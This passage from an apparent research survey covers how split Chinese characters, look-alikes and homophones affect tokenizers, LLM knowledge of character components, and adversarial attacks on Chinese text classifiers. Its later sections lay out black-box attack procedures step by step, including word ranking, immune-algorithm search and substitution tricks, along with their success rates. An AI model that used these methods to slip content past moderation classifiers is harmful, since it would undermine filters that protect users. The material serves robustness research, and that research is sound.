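The compatibility copy looks exactly like 精 but shares none of its bytes. Unless the software normalizes the text first, the model receives entirely different tokens. Splitting a character in two doubles the number of bytes, but not necessarily the number of tokens. 骆 takes two tokens in GPT-4o. Its parts, 马 ("horse") and 各 ("each"), are common characters that probably take one token each, so the split form would also take two.

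### What bytes reveal about shape

A character's bytes carry some information about its components, because Unicode orders characters mostly by radical. According to Haslett, two characters chosen at random share a radical about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent if their first two bytes are the same. Among characters that begin with the same token, the figure is about 70 percent in GPT-4, 92 percent in Llama 3 and 94 percent in GPT-4o.

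This is little help with look-alikes. Many of the best ones keep the sound component and change the radical, as when 睛 replaces 精, and the numbering does not reflect the sound component. 精 and 睛 share only their first byte, E7, which also begins thousands of other characters. 睛 and 青 share their second byte, 9D, but this is a coincidence, since 精 also contains 青 and has a different second byte.

Even characters with the same radical can differ in their first two bytes. Each block of 64 code points shares those two bytes, but the blocks don't line up with the radicals. For example, a boundary falls between 清 ("clear") and its variant 淸, so 清 begins with E6 B8 and 淸 with E6 B7.

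These fragments can also mislead models about a character's meaning. In GPT-4, 骆 ("camel") and 鞘 ("sheath") begin with the same token, a single byte that both characters share. 驮 ("to carry on the back") begins with a different token, even though it has the same horse component as 骆. Haslett asked the three models to rate how similar pairs of characters were in meaning, and found that such mismatches between tokens and radicals distorted the ratings. An attacker who swaps in a rare character may therefore also give the model misleading associations.

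Liu and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether working with bytes makes a classifier harder to attack. Bytes can represent every character, but a byte sequence that rarely appeared in training can be as unhelpful as an unknown token.

### Splitting adds meanings

When a writer splits 精 into 米 ("rice") and 青 ("green"), the model loses one token and gains two with meanings of their own. In a simple classifier that averages the embeddings of all the characters in a text, each character in the six-character review 这棵树很精美 contributes one sixth of the average, or about 17 percent. The split version has seven characters, so 米 and 青 together make up about 29 percent of the average, and the share of 美 drops from 17 to 14 percent.

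The parts of a split character can also bias the label. Splitting 好 ("good") into 女子 ("woman") replaces praise with a neutral noun. Splitting 树 ("tree") into 木对 introduces 对 ("correct"), which might make a review look slightly more favorable.

Splitting characters can push a long text past the model's length limit. Chinese BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including two markers the tokenizer adds at the start and end. A text of 400 characters fits, but splitting 30 percent of them in two makes 520 characters, and software commonly cuts off the excess. This hardly matters for reviews of about 80 characters.

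A model with BERT's structure could learn to combine 米 and 青 into something like 精, because its layers mix information from neighboring tokens. It would need examples, but internet users don't split characters often. Ordinary training text might include the most popular splits often enough for a large model to learn them, but probably not most of the thousands that a decomposition table can produce.

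### Adding components to the embedding

Since the lookup table ignores shape, some researchers build embeddings from smaller units. Haslett cites Shi and colleagues (2015) as an early example of models that supplement characters with information about their structure. In its simplest form, a component model adds the vectors of a character's parts to the vector of the whole:

v(精) = e(精) + u(米) + u(青)

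Here e is the character's own row and u is a row in a second table, for components. The sum for 睛 is e(睛) + u(目) + u(青). Both sums include u(青), so 精 and 睛 should be somewhat closer than in the ordinary table. How much closer depends on how large the component vectors are compared with the character vectors.

For a split character, suppose that the model treats 米 and 青 as having no smaller parts, so that each has just one component, itself. The two characters together then contribute

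v(米) + v(青) = e(米) + e(青) + u(米) + u(青)

Splitting 精 into 米青 keeps the same component vectors but replaces the character vector e(精) with e(米) and e(青). If the model had no character vectors and added up the component vectors across the text, it couldn't distinguish 米青 from 精. It also couldn't distinguish 员 ("member") from 呗 ("to chant"), which both consist of 口 and 贝.

Most models don't add up the whole text in this way. They process a sequence, in which 精 is one item and 米青 is two. Each of those two items has only one of the two components of 精, so the model still has to learn that these particular neighbors belong together. Sharing components inside a character therefore makes 米 and 青 each a little more like 精, but it doesn't make the pair equivalent to it.

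### Strokes and codes

The problem is easier to see with strokes, because they can be written out in a line. Cao, Lu and colleagues introduced cw2vec in 2018, a version of word2vec that learns from runs of consecutive strokes. Using h for a horizontal stroke, s for vertical, p for falling to the left, n for a dot or a stroke falling to the right, and z for bent, the strokes are:

| Form | Strokes |
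|---|---|
| 精 | nphspnhhshszhh |
| 睛 | szhhhhhshszhh |
| 米, then 青 | nphspn, hhshszhh |

精 contains twelve different runs of three consecutive strokes. 睛 shares six of them, all from 青. The separate characters 米 and 青 together contain ten, missing only the two that span both parts. If a program treated 米青 as one word and joined its strokes, it would get the same stroke string as 精, so a model that represented words only by their strokes would give the two the same embedding. A normal segmenter is more likely to treat 米 and 青 as separate words, which produces two embeddings.

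Si and colleagues build codes of this kind into the tokenizer. They first replace each character with a short code for its strokes, its pronunciation or the keys used to type it by shape, and end each code with #. They then build a vocabulary from pieces of these codes that appear often, which include whole characters and common phrases as well as fragments of characters.

With stroke codes, 精 becomes nphspnhhshszhh# and 米青 becomes nphspn#hhshszhh#, which differ by a single #. But 精 is common enough that its whole code is probably one token, while 米青 probably becomes two. Each token has its own row in the lookup table, so 精 and 米青 would then share no rows.

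Rare characters could benefit more. 鲭 ("mackerel") consists of 鱼 ("fish") and 青. If its full stroke code is too rare to be a single token, the tokenizer might cut it into the strokes of 鱼 followed by hhshszhh#, which is also the token for 青. The split form 鱼青 would then share its second token with the original.

Si and colleagues trained small BERT-style models with each tokenizer on the same 2.3 gigabytes of text from a Chinese online encyclopedia. The model using a tokenizer based on Wubi, a method of typing characters by shape, averaged 71.36 percent across ten tasks, compared with 70.75 percent for the model using one token per character. The Wubi tokenizer also cut the average length of a set of app descriptions from 289 tokens to 183, because fragments can represent rare characters and leave room in the vocabulary for phrases. It therefore works at least as well on ordinary text, but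 these results don't show that it resists altered characters.

Their tests of altered text replaced characters with others that sound the same, not with look-alikes or split characters, but they are still the best evidence on whether similar codes are enough. One tokenizer encoded each character as its pronunciation plus a number to distinguish it from others that sound the same, and another left the number out. The models had to sort news titles into 15 categories after the researchers replaced up to 37.5 percent of the characters.

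| Tokenizer | Unaltered titles | 37.5% of characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| One token per character | 64.10% | 25.20% |
| Pronunciation with a distinguishing number | 63.68% | 27.53% |
| Pronunciation only | 63.28% | 63.28% |

With the number included, the codes for the original and the replacement were almost the same, yet accuracy fell nearly as far as it did for ordinary characters. Without the number, the codes were identical, so the altered titles produced the same tokens and answers as the originals.

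A tokenizer for shapes could apply the same idea by leaving out the # between characters. 精 and 米青 would then have the same code, but so would 好 ("good") and 女子 ("woman"), the pair that also causes trouble for programs that try to undo splits. Si and colleagues also add numbers to distinguish characters with the same strokes, such as 人 ("person") and 八 ("eight"). Removing those numbers would protect against swaps like 士 ("soldier") for 土 ("earth"), but it would also merge the two words everywhere. In the sound experiment, merging homophones lowered accuracy on unaltered titles by only 0.4 points compared with the numbered version, because context usually made up for the lost distinction. That result may not hold for merged shapes.

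### Learning from pictures

Another approach is to give the model a picture of each character. 精 and 睛 have the same right half, so a network that detects visual patterns should produce partly similar numbers for them. This similarity is present from the start and doesn't depend on whether the characters appear in similar sentences.

*Learning Chinese Word Representations From Glyphs Of Characters* (2017) used a network that compresses a picture of a character into a few numbers and learns to redraw the picture from them. Adding these numbers to ordinary embeddings helped a little, especially with analogies between family members, probably because many words for female relatives contain 女 ("woman"). The researchers also tried building word embeddings from the pictures alone, but called this method "totally infeasible". They suspected that a word's context matters more than its shape.

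Later work made better use of pictures of characters. Dai and Cai (2017), in *Glyph-aware Embedding of Chinese Characters*, trained a network on raw pixels for two tasks, predicting text and finding word boundaries. *Glyce* (2019) added historical scripts, such as those on ancient bronzes, because older characters often look more like the things they represent. It also used a network designed for the layout of Chinese characters and trained it to identify characters from their pictures. Its models beat those that used only character or word ID numbers on a wide range of tasks, including sentence classification.

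*GlyphCRM* (2021) dropped the lookup table and represented each character only by a grayscale image, with added information about where things are in the square. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* also replaces token numbers with images, and focuses on how quickly a model learns from limited data. Both designs remove the separate table rows that keep 精 and 睛 apart, but training will still push the two characters' representations apart wherever the difference in meaning matters.

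Character images help less with splitting. In 精, the component 青 takes up half a square, but as a separate character it fills a whole one. A network that handles stretched shapes may respond to both in a similar way, but it still produces two sets of numbers for 米青 and one for 精, just as a component model does. Some researchers instead draw whole lines of text as images, so that 米青 becomes a wider version of 精. This is much closer to what a reader sees, but the model also has to distinguish the ordinary word 女子 ("woman") from a split 好 ("good").

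Zhang and colleagues tested whether shape information would protect a classifier from Argot. They combined glyph embeddings with the ordinary ones in a character-based classifier, then attacked it using only look-alike characters and without access to its internal workings. The attack's average success rate fell from 80.1 percent to 77.7 percent. A similar defense based on pronunciation did somewhat better against sound-based substitutions, lowering the success rate from 70.1 percent to 65.4 percent.

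The small effect has at least two plausible causes. The classifier still had the ordinary embedding of each character, so it could still rely on 睛 as a separate symbol. Argot also tries one word after another until the label changes, so another look-alike may succeed where one fails. The test covered only one type of classifier and one way of adding shape. Later encoders such as ChineseBERT and RoCBert build shape and sound into the language model itself.

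### Similarity scores for altered text

Some models produce a single embedding for a whole text, and search engines use these embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. *SinoGlyphBench* used one such model, BGE-M3, to compare an insulting nine-character sentence with three altered versions.

| Version | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Ordinary splitting | 0.67 |
| Cross-script substitution | 0.58 |
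| Extreme splitting | 0.54 |

The scores measure how far each alteration moves the text in BGE-M3's embedding space. The benchmark's text describes low scores as low "visual similarity", but the model receives tokens, not images. The compatibility copy of 精 would look identical to the original and could still lower the score if the software didn't normalize it.

Human preferences also suggest that the scores don't reflect appearance. The benchmark's readers usually preferred cross-script versions to split ones, but the cross-script version of this sentence has the lower score. A Japanese letter that looks like a Chinese component is a different token from a different language, which can easily affect the model's score more than a reader's judgment.

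Extreme splitting may also have scored lower partly because it changed more of the sentence, altering five of the nine characters where ordinary splitting altered three. All three scores come from a single sentence. Unrelated texts can also score well above zero in models of this kind, so without a comparison with unrelated sentences, it is unclear how much of the original meaning a score of 0.54 represents.

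## Do language models know what characters are made of?

A token's number doesn't encode the character's shape, but a model can still learn from text that 精 ("fine") consists of 米 ("rice") and 青 ("green"). Dictionaries and textbooks describe characters' components in words, and a model trained on them can repeat those descriptions.

Reciting a decomposition in this way is one of three abilities that matter for split text. The second is rebuilding 精 when asked which character 米 and 青 form. The third is noticing, without a hint, that 米青 in a sentence stands for one character. Nearly all published tests measure reciting or rebuilding, but understanding a disguised message also depends on noticing.

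### What models could name in 2024

In October 2024, Wu and colleagues used their collection of 14,648 characters to test the models of the time. They asked the models to give each character's layout, components, stroke count and stroke order, and to rebuild characters from their components. Some models received the characters as text and others as pictures.

| Model and input | Layout (F1) | First component | Second component | Rebuilding | Average error in stroke count |
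|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text | 35.4 | 57.9% | 6.3% | 38.8% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3, text | 23.7 | 70.0% | 5.6% | 40.4% | 1.3 |
| Claude 3, picture | 23.7 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 57.3% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o, picture | 26.7 | 6.0% | 0.4% | 67.4% | 1.7 |
| Ernie-4, picture | 54.3 | 41.0% | 34.2% | 71.8% | 1.8 |
| Most common answer | 52.9 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0% | 3.1 |

F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both wrong and missing answers. The last row shows the score for always giving the most common answer. GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored below this baseline on layout. GPT-4 also named the first stroke correctly only 27 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common stroke would be correct 32 percent of the time. The models were better at counting strokes.

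Ernie-4, from the Chinese company Baidu, looks strongest, but Wu and colleagues tested it by hand on only 100 characters. Its percentages in the table match whole numbers out of 38 or 39, so the scores may be based on even fewer characters. Ernie-4 often failed to detect rare characters in the pictures, and leaving those characters out would have raised its scores.

Most models named the first component correctly far more often than later ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 57.9 percent for the first component to 6.3 percent for the second and 0.2 percent for the third. Wu and colleagues suggest that models connect the first component with the character's meaning. In 花 ("flower"), the first component is 艹, which marks plants, and the second is 化, which gives a clue to the sound. A model could guess 艹 for many plants without knowing what the rest of the character looks like. The scoring may also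 explain part of the drop. If the answer key divides 树 ("tree") into 木 and 对, a model that answers 木, 又 and 寸 gets the second component wrong.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Instructions to reason step by step cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on the first component from 52.1 to 5.2 percent, and Claude 3's accuracy was much lower with pictures than with text. Neither change could have erased what the models had learned. The scores for splitting and rebuilding characters aren't directly comparable, because the splitting task included many rarer characters.

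Training a model on the task gives a better idea of what its embeddings contain. In *CNM-BERT*, Wu and Yan (2026) trained small language models on part of the same collection and tested them on other characters. One version of Chinese BERT scored 88.6 for layout and 80.5 for components. For rare characters missing from its vocabulary, which all become the same unknown token, it scored 12.4 and 6.1. The embeddings of familiar characters therefore contain information about structure, although the model needed examples to use it. Wu and Yan's own model scored 76.0 and 56.1 on the missing characters, but it receives each character's decomposition as input, which gives it part of the answer.

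### Splitting compared with rebuilding

In 2025, Edman and colleagues tested whether eleven open models could split Chinese characters, rebuild them from their parts, and detect whether a character contained a given part. The table shows the largest model from each family, plus a smaller Gemma model.

| Model | Splitting | Rebuilding | Is the part present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 16.4% | 22.8% | 78.8% |
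| Mistral 24B | 3.5% | 8.2% | 74.5% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2.0% | 8.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 11.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 2.5% | 81.1% |

Of the eleven models, the smaller Gemma model was the best at judging whether a character contained a given part, yet it split no characters correctly. Guessing gets about 50 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and a character's meaning can help a model do better than that. Edman and colleagues expect 木 ("tree") to be easier to identify in a character such as 樟 ("camphor tree"), where it contributes to the meaning.

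Ten of the eleven models rebuilt characters correctly more often than they split them correctly, and the eleventh scored the same on both tasks. Splitting requires getting every part right, while rebuilding requires only one character, often a common one. The expected answer for a split also includes a layout symbol, as in ⿰日免 for 晚 ("evening"). If the scoring required that symbol, a model could name both parts correctly and still fail.

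Korean writing, however, combines letters into square blocks, and seven of the same models were better at splitting these blocks than at rebuilding them. The best model split 66.4 percent of them, four times the best result for Chinese. Edman and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler structure of Korean blocks, or to training text that spells them out more often.

Newer models that reason before answering do much better. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on tasks in Chinese, English and Korean. One Chinese question asks which character 亻 and 乍 form (作, "to do"). Another asks how many of the characters in 盒答鸽拿操 contain 合 (four). *TASE* accepts several valid ways of splitting the same character, which avoids some of the scoring problems in the earlier tests.

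| Model | Splitting and combining | Counting components |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.5% | 22.6% |

These figures don't show exactly how well o3 splits Chinese characters, because they average the three languages and the English version of the first task involves joining fragments of words. But models have improved a lot since Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored only 20.5 percent here and was the best model at both splitting and rebuilding in the table from Edman and colleagues. Two Anthropic models show the same trend on 究 ("to investigate"). Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly split it into 小 and 糸, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 穴 and 九.

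### Explaining a split character without restoring it

The newest test of split characters is in *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, August 2026), which evaluated 18 models on Chinese internet slang, including 23 split-character expressions. In one task, the models explained an expression, and another language model judged the explanation. In the other, the models had to restore the original characters exactly.

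| Model | Explained correctly | Restored exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.4% | 13.6% |

Three native speakers explained 95.7 percent of the expressions correctly on average. There were so few expressions that each one changes a model's score by more than four percentage points. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

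A model can explain how a character was split and still fail to restore the original text. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained that 彳亍口巴 is a split form of 行吧 ("okay then"), but restored it as 好吧, a different way of saying "okay". Kimi-K2.5 explained that 口区 is 呕 ("to retch") in two pieces, but restored it as 呕吐, the usual two-character word for vomiting. Exact scoring counts both answers as failures, even though the models had explained the expressions correctly.

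Zhao, Miao and colleagues suggest that models mostly encounter slang in ordinary sentences, without an explanation of where it came from, so they learn what an expression means but get little practice in turning it back into the original characters. When asked for the characters, models tend to answer with the meaning.

### Does seeing the character help?

A model that takes images could, in principle, recognize that 米青 looks like a wide 精. In the 2024 tests, however, Ernie-4 and Kimi confused dense characters with more common look-alikes and sometimes mistook one component for the whole character.

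More recent models have similar problems. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find malformed characters in handwritten Chinese. The most common error was silently replacing a malformed character with the nearest real one. This kind of correction is unlikely to help with split characters, because 米 and 青 are both already well formed.

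*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) describes a related blind spot. The researchers took 100 four-character idioms and joined parts of different characters into new shapes that people could still read. Some instructions even told the models that each shape combined parts of two characters.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave models a cruder picture, a 16-by-16 grid of zeros and ones. On average, the models identified only 1.8 percent of the Chinese characters drawn this way. Speech models, which take questions as audio rather than text, also fail most questions about components and structure, according to *VocalBench-zh* (2025).

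### Why reciting doesn't lead to noticing

To recover split characters, a model has to notice them and then rebuild them:

share recovered = share noticed × share of those rebuilt correctly

If a model noticed half of the split characters in a text and rebuilt 80 percent of those, it would recover 40 percent. This calculation doesn't include how well the model can list a character's parts when asked. A question about the parts of 精 contains the character itself, which prompts the model to recall them, but in a split text the model sees only 米 and 青, each of which belongs to many other characters.

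Joining every possible pair of characters would also corrupt ordinary words such as 女子 ("woman"), so there is good reason to read the two characters separately. A direct request to combine 女 and 子 removes this difficulty by making clear that they belong together. Being able to rebuild a split character on request therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will notice one in a text either.

Models may also fail to use their knowledge of components during other tasks. Wu and colleagues tested this by asking models to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Some prompts told the models to look for unclear words, break them into components and use any hints. On one set of sentences, these prompts raised GPT-3.5's score from 59.1 to 64.6, and supplying the correct components raised it to 67.6. The score of Ernie-Lite, a smaller Baidu model, fell from 27.1 to 25.0 when it had to find the components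 itself, but rose to 32.7 when it was given the correct ones.

Results were mixed on finding names and word boundaries. GPT-4 gained 2.0 points at finding names in newspaper text, while a Qwen model lost 3.1. Many wrong answers came after a model had identified no words as unclear and skipped the components. Even when the prompt supplied the correct components for the labeling task, GPT-3.5 used them in only about 123 of 1,000 answers.

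Split characters are even easier to overlook. 米 and 青 are common characters, so nothing prompts a model that examines only unclear words to check them. A model asked whether a review is positive may never check whether the two are halves of one character.

Training a model on component tasks doesn't necessarily make it better at recovering altered text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on new examples of all their tasks, including restoring text altered with look-alike symbols. Its score for splitting and combining rose from 17.3 to 26.2 percent, but its restoration score fell from 4.0 to 3.6 percent. Both scores are again averages across three languages, and the Korean version of the restoration task used altered digits.

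None of these tests directly measures whether a model notices a split. The explanation task in *CNeo-Bench* comes closest, because its instructions don't mention splitting. But they identify the expression as slang and present it on its own, which signals that it is unusual. *CNeo-Bench* also takes its expressions from slang lists and other websites, so a model may have memorized 彳亍 as a word meaning "okay". It is much less likely to have seen 木对 used for 树. A test of noticing would put unfamiliar splits like this one into ordinary sentences and ask about something else, such as what the customer bought. It would also need sentences with pairs such as 女子 that should stay separate, to catch models that join characters too readily.

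## How often do these changes fool trained text classifiers?

A program that sorts reviews can often choose the right label without understanding an altered word such as 米青, because other words in the review express the same opinion. An attacker who alters characters at random will therefore waste most of the changes, so most attack programs start by finding out which words the classifier relies on.

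### Finding the words that matter

The usual black-box procedure needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores:

1. Submit the original text and record the confidence in its label.
2. Delete one word, submit the rest and record how far the confidence falls. Put the word back and do the same for every other word.
3. Rank the words from the largest fall to the smallest.
4. Alter the highest-ranked word, for example by swapping in a look-alike, and submit the result.
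5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise keep the most damaging alteration and continue with another word.

Suppose a classifier is 95 percent confident that 这棵树很精美 ("This tree is exquisite") is positive. Step 2 might give these invented scores:

| Deleted word | Remaining text | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 精美 ("exquisite") | 这棵树很 | 58% |
| 很 ("very") | 这棵树精美 | 91% |
| 树 ("tree") | 这棵很精美 | 93% |
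| 棵 (counting word) | 这树很精美 | 94% |
| 这 ("this") | 棵树很精美 | 95% |

The program would start with 精美. If 睛美 lowered the confidence in "positive" to 62 percent and 米青美 lowered it to 55 percent, the label would not change. The program would keep 米青美, move on to 很, and stop once the confidence fell below 50 percent.

In each round, Argot applies each of its five kinds of change separately to every important word, always starting from the same text. If no version changes the label, the one that lowered the confidence most becomes the starting text for the next round. With five important words, a round takes up to 25 submissions, in addition to the six needed for the ranking. The procedure doesn't work in this form if a service returns only labels without confidence scores.

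Programs also differ in how they test a word's importance. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) replaces the word with the unknown token instead of deleting it. This keeps the other words in place and is closer to what happens when a writer uses a character the model doesn't know.

### The first programs

The 2020 program WordChange attacked an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. Splitting alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by 31.36 percentage points on average. Splitting plus homophones lowered it by 45.44 points but produced the worst text quality of the program's three main strategies. WordChange used homophones for characters without a usable split, so part of the extra 14 points probably comes from characters that splitting couldn't change.

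A fall in accuracy differs from an attack success rate, which is the share of correct labels that the attack changes. If accuracy fell 31.36 percentage points from 90 percent, the success rate would be about 35 percent. The same fall from a lower starting accuracy would mean a higher success rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested Argot, also from 2020, on LSTMs and on CNNs, which look for informative patterns in short stretches of text. They built a word-based and a character-based version of each and trained them on about 25,000 reviews of hotels, books and electronics. Before the attack, all four models labeled around 90 percent of reviews correctly. The table also includes white-box results from the 2022 journal version, with perturbation rates in brackets.

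| Classifier | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|
| Character-based CNN | 93.73% (14%) | 99.73% (10%) |
| Word-based CNN | 98.31% (9%) | 97.88% (13%) |
| Character-based LSTM | 99.73% (13%) | 99.93% (10%) |
| Word-based LSTM | 99.05% (9%) | 98.99% (12%) |

These rates are for all five kinds of change together: look-alikes, splitting, similar sounds, synonyms and reordering. They show that the classifiers were fragile, but not which change was responsible.

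Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks succeed more often than black-box attacks and need fewer changes. Their figures support this only for the character-based models. The black-box attack did slightly better against the word-based models and altered fewer characters. One possible reason is that the black-box attack measures the effect of deleting a word, which is much closer to replacing it than the tiny embedding change measured by the white-box formula. Against character-based models, the white-box attack has the advantage of ranking single characters, so it can leave the rest of a word unchanged.

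Zhang and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, which had to make a CNN assign a particular wrong topic to news articles averaging 1,000 characters. Moving articles from "affairs" to "society" worked every time, with 10 percent of characters changed for the character-based CNN and 1 percent for the word-based one. Moving articles from "education" to "sports" was harder. Attacks on the character-based CNN succeeded 84 percent of the time and changed 37 percent of the characters, or about 370 in an average article. The researchers suspect the first pair was easier because its topics overlap.

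### Words break more easily than characters

Argot's black-box attack needed fewer changes against the word-based model in all 22 comparisons, two with reviews and twenty with news. Its success rate against that model was not always higher, as the two LSTMs show, so the clearest difference is in how much text the attacker has to alter. The attack probably needs fewer changes because altering one character can keep a word-based model from recognizing the whole word.

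The type of model also affected which changes Argot used. Look-alikes made up a larger share of the changes against character-based models, and reordering made up a larger share against word-based ones. This makes sense, because a word-based model is unlikely to have an entry for either the reordered 美精 or the look-alike 睛美. A character-based model still gets both original characters from 美精, but loses 精 in 睛美.

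### Look-alikes on their own

The journal version also tested each of Argot's changes separately. Look-alikes and similar sounds had the highest success rates on every model. Against the character-based CNN, look-alikes alone had a success rate of 80.1 percent, and adding the other four kinds of change raised it to 93.73 percent. Adding them also reduced the number of characters Argot had to alter, since it could use the most effective change for each word.

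Liu, Cai and Qi found look-alikes much less effective against newer models. They used 500 texts for each kind of change to attack a BERT classifier for shopping reviews and a RoBERTa classifier for news, both about 90 percent accurate. In one version of the review test, they rejected any altered text whose embedding had a cosine similarity below 0.9 with the original's. Four volunteers then rated, from 1 to 5, how well 30 of the remaining texts for each kind of change still matched their original labels.

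| Kind of change | Reviews | Reviews, with similarity limit | News | Match with original label (reviews with limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 81.2% | 56.5% | 74.9% | 2.94 |
| Words suggested by a language model | 53.7% | 48.0% | 75.4% | 3.41 |
| Same sound | 74.1% | 49.6% | 86.2% | 4.44 |
| Look-alikes | 43.2% | 31.0% | 60.2% | 3.75 |
| All four combined | 96.0% | 87.5% | 98.2% | 3.13 |

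Look-alikes had the lowest success rate in all three tests, even though the attack changed 37 to 46 percent of the characters. But the volunteers thought look-alikes preserved the label better than synonyms did. In one review, the synonym attack replaced a word for "terrible" with one that means "mediocre". If a classifier then changes the label, it may be responding to a real change in meaning, so the synonym attack's high success rate is partly an overcount.

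The type of model probably explains much of the gap between 80.1 and 43.2 percent, but the substitute characters also differed. Argot looks for the character most similar to the original, while *Expanding Scope* picks at random from characters that share part of the original's shape, which can produce weaker look-alikes.

Even these results don't separate the effect of shape from the effects of sound and meaning. One published example replaces 彩 in the word for "lottery" (彩票) with 踩 ("to step on"). Both are pronounced cǎi, so a reader could recover the word by sound. Another replaces 不 ("not") with 否, which also expresses negation.

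Changing 不 ("not") was especially effective. Liu, Cai and Qi report that replacing it with a look-alike or homophone often turned a negative prediction into a positive one. The complaint 这棵树不好 ("This tree is not good") is negative only because of 不, so when that character is replaced, the classifier may base its prediction on 好 ("good") alone.

### Pretrained models need more changes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran Argot against five classifiers built on pretrained language models, all about 95 percent accurate on ordinary reviews:

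| Model | Success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.47% | 37% |
| BERT, trained by hiding whole words | 81.16% | 32% |
| The same, with more training data | 80.08% | 33% |
| RoBERTa | 78.10% | 39% |
| ChineseBERT | 76.99% | 39% |

They call the improvement over CNNs and LSTMs "quite limited", but that judgment is based mainly on the success rate. The attack had to alter more than twice as much text. In an 80-character review, 37 percent is about 30 characters, compared with 11 for the character-based CNN. Argot's readability test dates from 2020, before these attacks, so it doesn't show that people can read texts with this many changes.

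ChineseBERT, which has shape and sound built in, was the hardest of the five to fool, but only about one point better than RoBERTa.

### Better ways to search

Ranking words once, at the start, has a weakness. After the first change, the classifier may rely on different words, but the ranking stays the same. Wang, Yang and colleagues, who developed the Sound-Shape Code attack, replaced the ranking with an immune algorithm. This method works on many altered texts at once and is loosely modeled on how the body selects antibodies:

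1. Make 40 versions of the text, each with one randomly chosen word replaced.
2. Score every version and divide them into a better half and a worse half.
3. Make five copies of each version in the better half. Give each copy a 70 percent chance of another change, then keep the best copy.
4. In the worse half, give each word a 50 percent chance of being replaced by the corresponding word from the best version so far.
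5. Repeat up to 30 times, and stop when the best version changes the label.

The score of a version is

S = (1 − P) − 0.5ρ

where P is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. ρ is the share of the 40 versions that differ from this one in no more than three words. Subtracting it keeps the program from filling up with near-copies. For example, a version with P = 0.30 and ten near-copies, counting itself, scores 0.70 − 0.5 × 10/40 = 0.575. One with P = 0.35 and only two scores 0.65 − 0.5 × 2/40 = 0.625. The second ranks higher, although the classifier is more confident in the correct label.

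Wang, Yang and colleagues ran the attack on 24 combinations of model and dataset, with 500 texts for each. It succeeded 97.27 percent of the time on average and changed 12.29 percent of the characters. Argot, which they rebuilt for comparison, averaged 94.68 percent and changed 14.88 percent. Against BERT, the new attack changed 7 percent of the characters in hotel reviews but 27 percent in the much shorter reviews from JD.com.

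To measure the effect of the search itself, they kept the same Sound-Shape substitutes and changed only the way the program chose among them:

| Search method, attacking BERT | News: success (changed) | Reviews: success (changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 87.88% (22.28%) | 88.27% (23.23%) |
| Particle swarm, another search over many versions | 87.01% (18.10%) | 89.55% (17.30%) |
| Immune algorithm | 93.51% (13.85%) | 96.16% (13.36%) |

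The immune algorithm had a success rate 6 to 8 points higher than ranking by deletion and made about 40 percent fewer changes. A new program can therefore look much stronger than an old one without having better look-alikes. The search also requires many submissions to the classifier. The paper gives 7,334 for BERT on the news texts, apparently the average for one text.

Xia and Zhang use beam search, which keeps several promising versions at each step, not just the best one. They measure how far a substitute departs from the original in form, pronunciation and formality. Their attack lowered the accuracy of a CNN, a recurrent network and BERT by at least 63.84 percentage points across two tasks. That is about twice the average drop WordChange achieved by splitting characters alone, but Xia and Zhang's other kinds of change and better search also contribute to the difference.

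CMAttack, the 2025 program from Wang, Liu and colleagues, mixes look-alikes with changes based on sound. One of its substitutes for 不 (bù) is 步u, a character with the same pronunciation followed by a Latin letter that repeats its vowel. The program had these results against BERT:

| Texts | Average length | Success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 70 words | 65.8% | 15.0% |
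| Shopping reviews | 30 words | 63.7% | 16.6% |
| News | 9 words | 44.2% | 17.9% |
| Spam text messages | 6 words | 34.6% | 18.0% |

The attack was slightly less successful against RoBERTa in every case. It succeeded more often on longer texts, as Zhang and colleagues had also observed with Argot. An attacker who can alter 18 percent of the words can change about one word in a six-word message, while a 70-word review offers many more combinations.

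Wang, Liu and colleagues also checked that people could still label the altered texts correctly. Human accuracy on hotel reviews fell from 97.0 percent to 94.6 percent after the attack, while BERT's fell from 94.5 percent to 32.3 percent. The pattern was similar for the other texts, so most of BERT's new labels were wrong. They didn't report a separate success rate for look-alikes. Ordinary homophones alone fooled BERT on 34.1 percent of shopping reviews, a little more than half the rate for the full attack.

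### When the substitute doesn't have to look similar

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, needed far fewer changes because they did not require substitutes to look like the original characters. Their attack is white-box, so it can calculate which small shift in the characters' embeddings would push the classifier toward a wrong label. It then replaces each shifted embedding with the nearest one that belongs to a real character. Most characters stay the same because their embeddings barely moved.

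The program looks for the movement e that makes this total as small as possible:

L(e) = ‖e‖ + c · g(x′)

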